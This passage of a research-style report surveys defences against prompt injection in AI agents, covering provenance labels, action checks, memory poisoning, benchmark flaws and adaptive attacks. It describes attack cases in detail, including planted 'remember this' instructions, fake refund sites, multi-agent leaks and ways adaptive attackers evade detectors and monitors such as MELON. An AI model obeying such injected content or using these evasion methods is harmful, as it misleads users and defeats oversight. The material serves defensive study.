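Tracking every value requires new software around the model. A simpler option is to consider all of an agent's capabilities together and avoid dangerous combinations. One such combination is the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication, a term the Frontier Model Forum takes from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Willison advised people who connect tools themselves to avoid this combination entirely, because no vendor can protect a set of tools that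 the user has put together.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a similar rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's, which covers only ways to send data out. Meta's rule therefore also applies to an agent that could delete files or make a payment. But Meta's rule is more permissive in one respect, since it allows all three properties if a person approves the agent's actions or there is another reliable check.

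One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and has access to the user's private information. Meta would require a person to confirm every reservation or payment and would let the assistant open only web addresses returned by trusted sources. An agent may also change its properties partway through a session, for example by researching something online and then permanently losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

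Willison liked much of this but objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that Meta's diagram labels the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as safe. An agent with that combination can do harm even without access to private data, for instance if a hostile page tells it to vandalise a public document. Meta says that the rule protects against the most serious consequences but doesn't replace least privilege or other defences.

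The Rule of Two is much easier to apply than labels but much cruder, because it treats the whole session as exposed once the agent can read untrusted content. With labels, an agent could read a hostile page and still email the airline at a trusted address.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Requests like "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" are the hardest for these systems. The planning model can't know the tasks until it reads the list, and if an outsider could have edited the list, reading it exposes the model to attack. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of separating planning from reading.

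How much this matters depends on the type of work. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's workplace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as depending on data in this way, compared with 43.8% of its banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES was meant to block these tasks, so some of its banking failures were intended.

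Some researchers accept the loss. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 authors who propose deliberately limiting agents so that they cannot do arbitrary tasks. FIDES's yes-or-no questions and PRUDENTIA's endorsements recover some of what is lost, although the main FIDES tests did not include the restricted answers.

Restricted answers can also leak information. If an agent chooses between two messages based on whether a private file mentions an illness, the recipient can tell whether it does from the message that arrives, even if neither message contains private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that labels tracking the data but not the choice between branches cannot protect every plan. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to cover such choices. FIDES doesn't track them, because doing so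 would rule out almost any action visible to outsiders once the agent had read something secret. Costa and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off, since the attacker learns only a limited amount.

### Labels that spread to everything

A model's answer may depend on any part of its prompt, so the only safe label for the answer is the strictest one in the prompt. After the agent reads a single untrusted page, everything it writes must be labeled untrusted too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion", where everything ends up with the same label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

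Restricting actions by the origin of data can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In the FIDES tests, the basic agent with labels and policies, but no way to hide untrusted data from the planning model, completed only 37.5% of banking tasks, down from 98.8%. FIDES completed 52.5% by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's prompt.

More precise labels might recover more of the useful actions that origin-based rules block. One proposal is to estimate how much information an answer carries from each source. Another is to give more trust to signed documents from known authors, which could help a coding agent that has to follow a software manual.

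More precise tracking can also find influences that FIDES misses. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs how data moved through an agent's run. In 400 scenarios that its developers wrote, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928 out of 1, against 0.522 for FIDES. Because it works after the run has finished, it can help an investigator but cannot block a bad action.

### Who decides what to trust

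Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL's developers list this among its limitations, and Willison says he finds security policies hard to think through even after two decades in application security. Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They suggest sharing common rules between tools and reserving the strictest checks for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders. Even correct policies may not be enough. *SoK* (2026) points out that several permitted data flows can add up to a harmful one.

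CaMeL and FIDES also assume that the user's request, the tools and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so a poisoned tool description or a prompt hidden behind a web link gets the highest level of trust. With the link, the planning model would turn the attacker's request into a program, and the interpreter would treat that program as what the user wanted.

An agent can also treat untrusted data as trusted when another agent passes it on. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one to read a database, one to send notifications, and one to coordinate the other two. The user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie. The coordinator correctly received a hostile database entry as untrusted data. But it then included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification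 agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending untrusted values between agents separately from the instructions. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the fix. Ordinary attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap, but an attacker who knew about it could target it. The agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

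### False content in a permitted plan

An attacker can do harm without changing the agent's plan. Suppose a user asks an agent running FIDES to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The attacker can write an instruction in one of the emails for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The user chose both the action and the recipient, so the policy allows the agent to send the empty summary.

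Costa and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a stricter policy that also requires the content of the message to be trusted, but an agent under that policy could no longer send anyone a summary of a stranger's email. They also treat answers to the user as harmless, so the false support number in the airline example breaks no rule. FIDES could apply policies to answers too, but banning untrusted content in answers would stop the assistant from reporting almost anything it found on the web.

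## Which harms get past a check on outbound actions

A false phone number in an answer breaks no rule in FIDES, and it would get past most action checks too. We can find other harms that would get past by imagining a check that receives every outbound action the agent proposes, in full detail, and applies its rules without error. The rules may come from the operator or the user's request, but the check never receives the pages and emails the agent has read. Stricter enforcement can't prevent any harm that gets past this check.

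Two real systems come close to this design. *Progent* (2025) uses ordinary software to enforce fixed rules about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. Chrome's "User Alignment Critic" is a model that vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. Google gives it only a description of the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so a hostile page can't influence it directly. Google says this leaves the Critic with less context but also a simpler job.

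The perfect check gives different results for four kinds of harm:

| Harm | Example | Would the perfect check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| False answer | The assistant gives the user a scammer's phone number | No, because there is no harmful action to examine |
| Wrong target | The assistant submits a refund form to a fraudster's site | Only if the rules identify the right site |
| Poisoned memory | The assistant saves a false fact and relies on it weeks later | Not when the assistant saves it, and only sometimes later |
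| Foreign action | The assistant emails the user's files to a stranger | Yes |

Checking only outbound actions therefore leaves an agent's inbound channels exposed. Inbound screening would not fully close this gap, because some of these harms get past it too.

### False answers

When an assistant passes on a scammer's phone number, its tool calls are the searches and page views needed to answer the user's question. The harm comes when the user dials the number on their own phone, where no check on the agent applies.

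*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) says a primary limitation of Progent is that it controls tool calls but doesn't address attacks on the text an agent writes. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) notes that an attacker who poisons an agent's context can gain control of either its tools or its final answer. OpenAI says its link check doesn't guarantee that "a site won't try to socially engineer you".

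Some tests define attacks in a way that excludes false answers. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios*, which introduced the SEA tests, defines a social engineering attack on an agent as an attempt to make it carry out tool calls that lose money or leak sensitive information. A model could resist every attack of this kind and still give its user a scammer's phone number.

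### The right action with the wrong target

A check that doesn't read web pages can base its decision only on the user's request u and the proposed action a:

decision = f(u, a)

Suppose the user wants a refund, and the assistant proposes to submit the booking reference to a site that the rules don't mention. The site may belong to the airline or to a fraudster, but u and a are the same in both cases, so the check has to make the same decision. It either blocks the airline's site or allows the fraudster's. Better reasoning inside f can't change this, because the check needs another fact, such as the airline's real web address.

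For well-known companies, an operator can record who owns each site in a list of approved sites. Google Cloud describes a related limit in Chrome, which restricts the agent to sites strictly relevant to its current task. That should keep an agent seeking a refund out of the user's bank account, but a fake refund site also looks highly relevant to the task. The limit helps here only if the relevance check can also identify the site's owner.

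Outbound actions are harder to check when an agent operates a browser. A tool for sending money has a field for the recipient, which a rule can compare with a list. A browser agent may only click a button, and the click itself doesn't name a recipient. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) considers least privilege necessary against prompt injection, but points out that such rules suit tools with well-defined meanings better than agents that use a browser, computer or phone.

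The AgentBait experiments don't measure the purest form of this harm, because Wu and colleagues exclude cases where the page contradicts nothing the agent knows and they consider the attacker's goal identical to the user's. One of their examples is booking a flight and entering the required personal data.

This exclusion makes sense for their purpose of measuring how far a page can divert an agent from its task, because an agent that books the flight its user wanted hasn't been diverted. But the user's and the attacker's goals are identical only if you ignore who receives the money. The traveller wants the money to go to an airline, and a fraudster who runs the booking site wants to keep it.

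Reverse social engineering aims at the cases that a check on outbound actions misses, because the attacker needs the victim to do only what the victim came to do. Asking for something unrelated would make the fraud easier to notice, so a skilled attacker has good reason to stay within the task.

Wu and colleagues also treat blacklists and checks of a site's authenticity as separate from their study. These may be the most useful protections against a wrong target, because they help establish whether a site is legitimate, which can't be determined from the request and the action alone.

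### Poisoned memory

Memory poisoning means planting false information or instructions in an agent's long-term memory. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were attempting it on the open web to promote themselves. They used "Summarize with AI" buttons with prefilled prompts that contained both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it treats it as the user's own preference in later conversations and may recommend the company.

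Microsoft reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, in more than a dozen industries including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools, including a ready-made package for adding the buttons to a website, had made the technique easy.

These figures cover attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many changed an assistant's memory. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour.

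A perfect check on outbound actions would not have helped. Saving a note in the agent's own memory doesn't change an outside system, the later recommendation is only an answer, and people take every consequential step. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example in which a finance chief clicks one of these buttons and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant recommends the company that planted the note, and the finance chief's company signs a contract worth millions.

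The security company Forcepoint demonstrated a travel version of this attack, according to IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* The attacker publishes what looks like an emergency booking advisory, with hidden text for AI systems. The agent's browser tool downloads the page, and a separate program extracts all the text, visible and hidden, for the model to read. The agent saves the hidden text as a useful fact. When the user later asks for travel advice, the agent recommends the attacker's fake booking provider. In this case, an inbound screen could discard any text that a human visitor wouldn't see.

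A false memory can also lead to an outbound action. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note saying that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. An action check should block the upload if it considers only the current request, which mentions no upload, but if it also consults the agent's memory, it will treat the attacker's note as permission. Ignoring memory avoids this problem, but the check will then also block or question actions based on preferences that the user really did express.

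Pulipaka and colleagues hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. They measured separately whether the assistant saved a false memory, whether the memory came back in a later conversation, and whether the assistant then followed it.

The first stage succeeded 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 64.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the false memories were about the user's preferences or beliefs. False memories designed to change the assistant's later actions were harder to plant, with success rates of 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Sonnet.

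Whether the false memory affected a later request depended on the request's topic. When the two were related, the program that selects memories to add to the prompt retrieved the false one at least 94% of the time, and the models then acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. When they were unrelated, the program retrieved it at most 18% of the time. A false note about booking providers could therefore stay unused through weeks of other work and be retrieved when the user needed a flight.

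The delay can also hide attacks from testing. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some changed the agent's behaviour gradually, and others took effect only after a trigger. Both could evade evaluations that looked at one step at a time, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. An action check could miss them for the same reason, since it usually looks at one step at a time too.

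### Actions foreign to the task

Action checks work best when the action has nothing to do with the task. No ordinary refund requires the assistant to email private files to a stranger, so a rule against it hardly affects honest users. The check works regardless of whether the page was hostile or who wrote it. In Chrome, after a veto, the planning model receives the Critic's reasons and can make a new plan.

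These attacks are also common, at least among those developers notice. OpenAI says the attacks it sees developed against ChatGPT most often try to make the assistant send secret information from a conversation to a third party. Most of the ones it knows of fail because the trained model refuses, and Safe Url is meant to stop the rest.

Action checks therefore work best against the attacks that a well-trained model already resists. They add less protection to ChatGPT than they would to an agent with a weaker model, such as the DeepSeek agent that ClawGuard protected from malicious skill files. But even a strong model sometimes fails, and a fixed rule does not fail for the same reasons.

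A broad request can make it hard to tell which actions don't belong to the task. In OpenAI's example, a hostile email contained instructions to submit an employee's details. That would look out of place if the user had asked for a weather forecast, but the user had asked about a new employee process. Attackers therefore have a reason to make an unrelated action seem to belong to the task.

### The three airline outcomes

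The table assumes that the assistant has access to the user's files and email, and that each defence works alone in its usual form.

| Outcome | Action check | Inbound screening | Trained model | Provenance rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The assistant gives the user a false support number | No. There is no harmful action to examine | Probably not. The number looks like any other | Sometimes, if the model doubts the source | No, because the rules usually don't cover answers |
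| (b) The assistant enters booking details on a fraudulent form | No, unless its rules name the airline's real site | Probably not. The page reads like a refund form | Sometimes, if the model checks who owns the site | Yes, but they also stop the real site if the assistant found it through a search |
| (c) The assistant emails the user's files to a stranger | Yes | Often, because the instruction has nothing to do with a refund | Usually, with the best current models | Yes |

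Nobody has run all four defences on this example, so the entries for inbound screening and the trained model are judgements based on tests on other tasks.

No defence reliably prevents the assistant from giving the user the false phone number. The most promising remedy is to take phone numbers from a database of vetted businesses, so that the assistant never has to rely on the hostile page. This remedy doesn't fit any of the four columns.

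For the fraudulent form, the difference between an action check and provenance rules is smaller than it looks in the table. An action check with the airline's address in its rules would stop the form, but someone has to get that address from a source they trust, such as the booking email. A check that got the address from a trusted source automatically would be using provenance.

The last row is the only one where several defences are likely to work, so a developer can combine them there and rely on the others if one fails.

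### Whether the gap is only misinformation

People who favour action checks can accept these results and still defend their priorities. They can argue that false answers and wrong targets are misinformation, and that it is unfair to blame action checks for a problem no security filter has solved. Both OpenAI and Yu and colleagues have pointed out that inbound screening misses misinformation too.

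The comparison with screening is fair, but it doesn't rule out a defense. Most lies are hard to detect because nobody has a record of the truth to compare them with. But an airline publishes its phone number and web address, so a search company can keep a verified copy.

The reply also leaves out poisoned memory. The Microsoft prompts contained an explicit instruction to remember something, and a screen that covers prompts arriving through links has some chance of finding it. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, the best document scanner scored above 0.96 at locating the planted text. But in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the study behind MemGhost, a detector called DataSentinel missed 91.59% of the study's emails.

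A second argument for action checks, and a plausible one, is that foreign actions cause the worst losses. Someone who calls a scammer can become suspicious and hang up, and banks can sometimes reverse a charge. But an agent with access to a mailbox can leak it within seconds, and nobody can recall the data. The SEA paper similarly warns that attackers are turning from information in text to fund transfers, credentials and money that agents manage.

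The damage an attack can do depends mostly on what the agent has access to. If a company's agent pays a genuine invoice into a fraudster's account, the company may lose as much as it would from an unrequested transfer. The invoice payment would also be harder to stop, because the company did owe the money.

There doesn't appear to be any published count of real incidents by type of harm. OpenAI's remark about data theft gives no figures and concerns attacks developed against one product. Microsoft counted prompts, while the Israeli researchers who studied false support numbers counted targeted brands, so their totals can't be added or compared.

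The available reports are probably biased in how they cover both kinds of harm. Security researchers like to demonstrate foreign actions, because a stolen file is clear proof that an attack worked. Companies may undercount false answers, as Google's and OpenAI's responses to the Israeli researchers suggest. The named victims described earlier lost money, or nearly did, through phone calls, while many of the most alarming attacks on agents' tools were staged demonstrations. These cases are a reason to take false answers seriously, but they don't establish that false answers cause more harm overall.

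### What counts as an action

These verdicts depend on which events the check examines. If a developer also required approval for every change to the agent's memory, MemGhost would be much easier to stop. The user asked the agent to go through the inbox, and saving a lasting note about something else isn't part of that task.

Much of the value of an agent's memory comes from the useful things it saves without being asked. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories freely improves performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. Saving only what a user explicitly asks the agent to remember would protect against MemGhost, but the agent would no longer save other useful information.

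Forcepoint proposes that software give each new memory a risk score and then reject a risky one, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user, according to IT Pro. This works only if the software or the user can recognise a bad memory. AgentDoG, a monitor that compares the full record of an agent's run with the user's task, missed 93.46% of MemGhost attacks on OpenClaw and 40.38% of those on an agent built with the Claude Code SDK. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that defences applied when an agent saves a memory are much less effective against attacks that go beyond planting a single false entry. For example, several entries may be harmful only in combination, so checking each one separately finds nothing wrong.

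Telling the user about new memories may help more. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. The rate of complete success, which required the attack to stay hidden, fell from 75.0% to 1.8% against GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but it usually disclosed something that could alert the user. A notice from the software itself would be more reliable, because it wouldn't depend on a model that the attacker may have influenced.

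In some assistants, a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and selects what to save, so the agent doesn't use tool calls to save memories. Pulipaka and colleagues planted false preferences or beliefs in this setup 75.0% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 13.6% of the time with Sonnet 4.6. A check on the agent's own tool calls would miss these changes, so the developer would need another check inside the memory program.

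Unless the software recorded that the prompt came from a link, the "Summarize with AI" buttons would get past even a strict rule, because the check would classify the memory as requested by the user.

Developers could also treat an answer as an action if it contains a phone number or a link. The check would then examine the false support number for Emirates before the user saw it. But it would still need a reliable record of the airline's real number to detect the error.

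Safe Url tests whether an address is already public. That test would not show whether a number is genuine, because the scammer has posted the false number in as many public places as possible. The check would need a list of verified numbers and a policy for businesses that aren't on it. It could withhold unlisted numbers, which would make the assistant less useful for small companies, or show them with their source and a warning.

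With such a list, a check on answers could stop outcome (a) for major airlines, and a similar list of web addresses could stop outcome (b). The check would not stop false advice that contains no number or link. In Microsoft's example, the assistant only had to say that one cloud provider was better than the others.

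## How far the test results can be trusted

Unlike the perfect action check imagined above, real ones have gaps in their rules and make mistakes, as do all the other defences. Developers usually judge a defence by the share of attacks that still succeed against it in a test. Supporters of each approach can cite a test in which that share fell almost to zero. But most tests don't allow for a real attacker's ability to study the defence in advance and try again after a failure.

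### A filter on each side of the tool

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) put one filter before an agent's tools and one after them. Both filters are ordinary language models with a prompt and no special training. The Minimizer reads each outgoing tool call and removes private data that the user's task doesn't need. The Sanitizer rewrites each tool result to remove anything that looks like an injected instruction.

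They tested the filters on four public benchmarks, including AgentDojo and τ-bench. Agent Security Bench gives an agent two-step tasks and a set of tools, some of which belong to an attacker. InjecAgent simulates malicious tools whose replies never change. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Benchmark | Filter | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
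| AgentDojo | None | 83.02% | 50.01% | 57.69% |
| AgentDojo | Minimizer | 70.01% | 50.03% | 18.15% |
| AgentDojo | Sanitizer | 74.09% | 69.15% | 0.00% |
| AgentDojo | Both | 58.41% | 58.59% | 0.00% |
| Agent Security Bench | None | 72.83% | 68.75% | 68.75% |
| Agent Security Bench | Sanitizer | 64.25% | 63.42% | 16.33% |
| InjecAgent | None | Not measured | Not measured | 8.30% |
| InjecAgent | Sanitizer | Not measured | Not measured | 0.30% |
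| τ-bench | None | 51.73% | 47.40% | 56.09% |
| τ-bench | Sanitizer | 59.09% | 63.91% | 0.00% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim "perfect security" on all four benchmarks, which seems inconsistent with the 16.33% attack success rate on Agent Security Bench. They explain that some of the attacker's tools in that benchmark are harmless, so the Sanitizer has nothing to remove, but the benchmark counts any use of these tools as a successful attack. They saw the same general pattern with three open models, Llama 3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

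On AgentDojo, the inbound filter clearly beat the outbound one, the Minimizer, but the Minimizer is a weak form of outbound control. It removes surplus data from a tool call but still lets the call go ahead, so it can't stop a payment the user never asked for. An action check that blocked such calls might have done much better.

The Sanitizer also matched CaMeL's 0% attack success rate while completing more tasks (74.09%, against a published 53.60% for CaMeL). But unlike CaMeL's protection, the Sanitizer's depends on recognising an attack. A benchmark made up of recognisable attacks can't show how much more protection CaMeL would give against attacks the Sanitizer doesn't recognise.

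### Flaws in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some of the benchmarks were faulty. In several AgentDojo tests, the injected text replaces information that the agent needs, such as the items and amounts on a bill, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attacker. Other tests score too strictly. In one, the agent has to send a colleague a summary, and it fails if the colleague receives a second new message, even when the summary is right. After corrections, an unprotected GPT-4o agent completed 72.19% of tasks under attack, up from 60.87%.

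Agent Security Bench has a more serious fault. At each step, it adds the attacker's tools to the ones the agent has selected. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose from all the tools, including the attacker's, attack success against an unprotected agent fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. An agent with no defence therefore did better on the corrected benchmark than an agent protected by the Sanitizer had done on the original.

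Its measure of usefulness is also poor, because it only checks whether the agent called certain tools. One Llama model got a perfect score by calling every tool at every step. InjecAgent doesn't measure usefulness at all, so a defence that blocked everything would look ideal.

The team also tried stronger attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, because repairing the scoring doesn't strengthen the attacks themselves. They started with a standard attack and, if it failed, tried seven templates that disguise the instruction as trustworthy background information. If those failed too, a language model with information about the defence revised the attack over ten rounds, using feedback from each failure.

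The Sanitizer's rate rose from 0% to 12.5% with the templates and 30.0% with the revisions. For PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, the rate rose from 8.0% to 72.0% with the templates and 75.5% with the revisions.

The published results of this harder test don't include the Minimizer. On the standard attacks, the Sanitizer alone had already brought attack success to zero, so adding the Minimizer made the agent less useful and no safer. Those attacks were too weak to show whether a second layer of defence helps. In the harder test, the Minimizer might have stopped some of the 30% of attacks that succeeded, particularly those that steal data.

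### Attacks designed for the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

The tests used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence and revised after each failure. In most of these attacks, software wrote an attempt, scored how close it came to working, and used the score to write the next one. Over 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

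| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Careful wording or marking of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, up to 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for StruQ and Circuit Breakers |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, over 90% for the others |
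| A hidden test of the content | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences, so the table can't show which defence is best. RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, while the other defences in the list mostly concern prompt injection. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy at the attacker's task.

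Adaptive attacks succeeded much more often than fixed ones, which had succeeded on AgentDojo as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-based defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Many of the adaptive attacks presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, which doesn't help if the agent already treats the attacker's step as part of that request. Detectors had difficulty catching such text because it looks like an ordinary office policy.

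MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON flags the results as containing an injection. Attacks written without knowledge of this defence succeeded 76% of the time. Attackers who knew how it worked told the model to behave normally when summarising, which raised the success rate to 95%.

People were still better attackers than software. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person in the competition succeeded in every scenario.

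These attackers arguably had unrealistic advantages. They had plenty of computing power and, when attacking a detector, could see its confidence score after each attempt. Someone who plants text on a web page and waits doesn't see that score and gets little other feedback. Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how difficult that would be for a criminal. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

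Attackers can often test their attacks in advance. A criminal can buy access to the same commercial agent that a victim uses, practise on it in private, and publish only the attack that works. MemGhost did something similar by training its email writer against a copy of the target agent.

The results for training apply to models that learned from a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training made models meaningfully robust only when developers kept generating new attacks during training. OpenAI's GPT-Red works this way, so the failure of StruQ and MetaSecAlign doesn't show that OpenAI's newer models would fail as badly.

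### Do action checks hold up better?

None of the twelve defences in the study restricts an agent's actions with fixed rules or tracks where data came from, so the study did not test those approaches. Their supporters still often cite it as evidence against filters and training. Five of its researchers, including Carlini, also worked on CaMeL, so they probably had a view about which designs were more promising.

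*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that developers are testing action-level defences against fixed sets of attacks, as they once tested filters, and that current confidence in these defences is premature. It proposes adaptive tests and applies them to Progent, whose developers had published their own adaptive analysis.

An adaptive attacker can't use persuasive wording to get around a fixed rule, such as one that forbids email to strangers, and has to find a harmful action the rule permits. In the attack on Claude's chat assistant described earlier, Ayush Paul found one in the tool's ability to follow links. A good adaptive test of an action check would therefore look for harmful actions the check permits, as well as for persuasive wording.

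Some evidence suggests that ordinary software blocks attacks more reliably than a model protecting itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations of defences with more than 20,000 attacks from an automated attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail was a program that checked each answer before the user saw it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

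This test favored the program, because a hidden password is far easier to define than a false support number. It still shows that checking answers as well as actions can work when developers know exactly what must not leak.

The same study found that, with only their default safety settings, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret they held, although Claude took longer. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used a group of AI agents that searched for attacks together and shared notes. It concluded that prompt injection remains unsolved even in the most robust models. More capable models also seemed to work together better as attackers, so progress in AI may help attackers as well as defenders.

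### The same agent through different channels

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested the OpenClaw agent on a real server with working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts that the researchers controlled. Many earlier tests only simulated such services. An average over many attacks can still hide large differences between channels.

LivePI has 169 cases across seven channels: WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, email, local documents, links to code repositories, and Gist, a site for posting notes and code. The attacker has one of five goals, such as forwarding private emails, turning off the firewall or sending cryptocurrency. The table combines the three chat services and shows how often attacks succeeded without the extra defence described below:

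| Model | Group chat (15 cases) | Email (50) | Local documents (50) | Repository links (4) | Gist (50) | All cases (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

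The group chat result occurred because OpenClaw gave messages from group members the role "user", although it labelled tool results correctly. An attacker who had never been paired with the agent could therefore post in the group and have the model treat the message as a request from its user. Training a model to rank its user above outsiders can't help when the software labels an outsider's message as the user's.

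Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 cases, 15 of which were group chats. Leaving out those 15 cases lowers its attack success rate from 10.7% to 1.9%. A developer who saw only the overall rate might look for a better model, when the first step should be to correct the label.

The group chats also differ from the other channels because the attacker addresses the agent directly. Where the agent fetched or opened the content itself, the results still varied widely. Posts on Gist almost never worked, while a file on the agent's own machine worked half the time against GLM-5. The models may trust local files more than web pages, but the experiment didn't test this. The results for repository links show that the attack can work, but they come from only four cases, too few to give a reliable rate.

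Zhao and colleagues then added a defence with two layers. Ordinary software looks for known injection patterns before the model reads anything, and a set of rules then allows each tool call, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model they tested this way, attack success fell from 27.2% to 0%. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, the rules interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls.

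The result for combining inbound screening with an action check looks excellent, but the team doesn't claim that the defence would work as well elsewhere. They wrote seven of the rules specifically for the resources that LivePI attacks, and many of the tools in the ordinary tasks fell outside those rules.

An attack also counts as stopped in the 0% figure if the defence sent it to a person for review. If those reviewers were as careless as Anthropic's testers, some of these attacks would succeed.

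All five of the attacker's goals in LivePI are actions unrelated to the user's task, the kind that action checks handle best. The models' scores and the defence's 0% result don't cover attacks that use a false support number or a convincing refund form.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

A low success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has the same chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

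P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

As with false alarms over a long task, a 1% chance becomes about 63% over 100 attempts. Other values show how quickly the risk grows:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. In the test described earlier, a strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time on the first attempt. The formula predicts more than 99% success within 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, and repeating an attack in a hard scenario gains little. Learning from each failure raises the success rate instead, because it makes later attempts more likely to work than the first.

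A low success rate can be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which victim falls for the trick. If 100,000 agents read a hostile page and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is 100,000 × 0.001 = 100, whether or not the attempts are independent. A company that deploys one agent may reasonably accept a risk of 0.1%, but the maker of a browser with millions of users has to expect victims.

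The same arithmetic limits what a perfect score can prove. None of the 720 injections in the independent test of Claude Code's auto mode succeeded. But if the true success rate were 0.4%, about one in eighteen tests of that size would also record no successes, and an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once. Rehberger's targeted attack on auto mode needed fewer attempts than that, so a new kind of attack can matter more than any number of repetitions of an old one.

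### What attackers have planted so far

Adaptive tests show what a determined attacker could do, but most attackers on the open web are currently much less skilled. In a study published in April 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, for hidden instructions to AI systems. Google scanned the pages for familiar phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and had people check the results.

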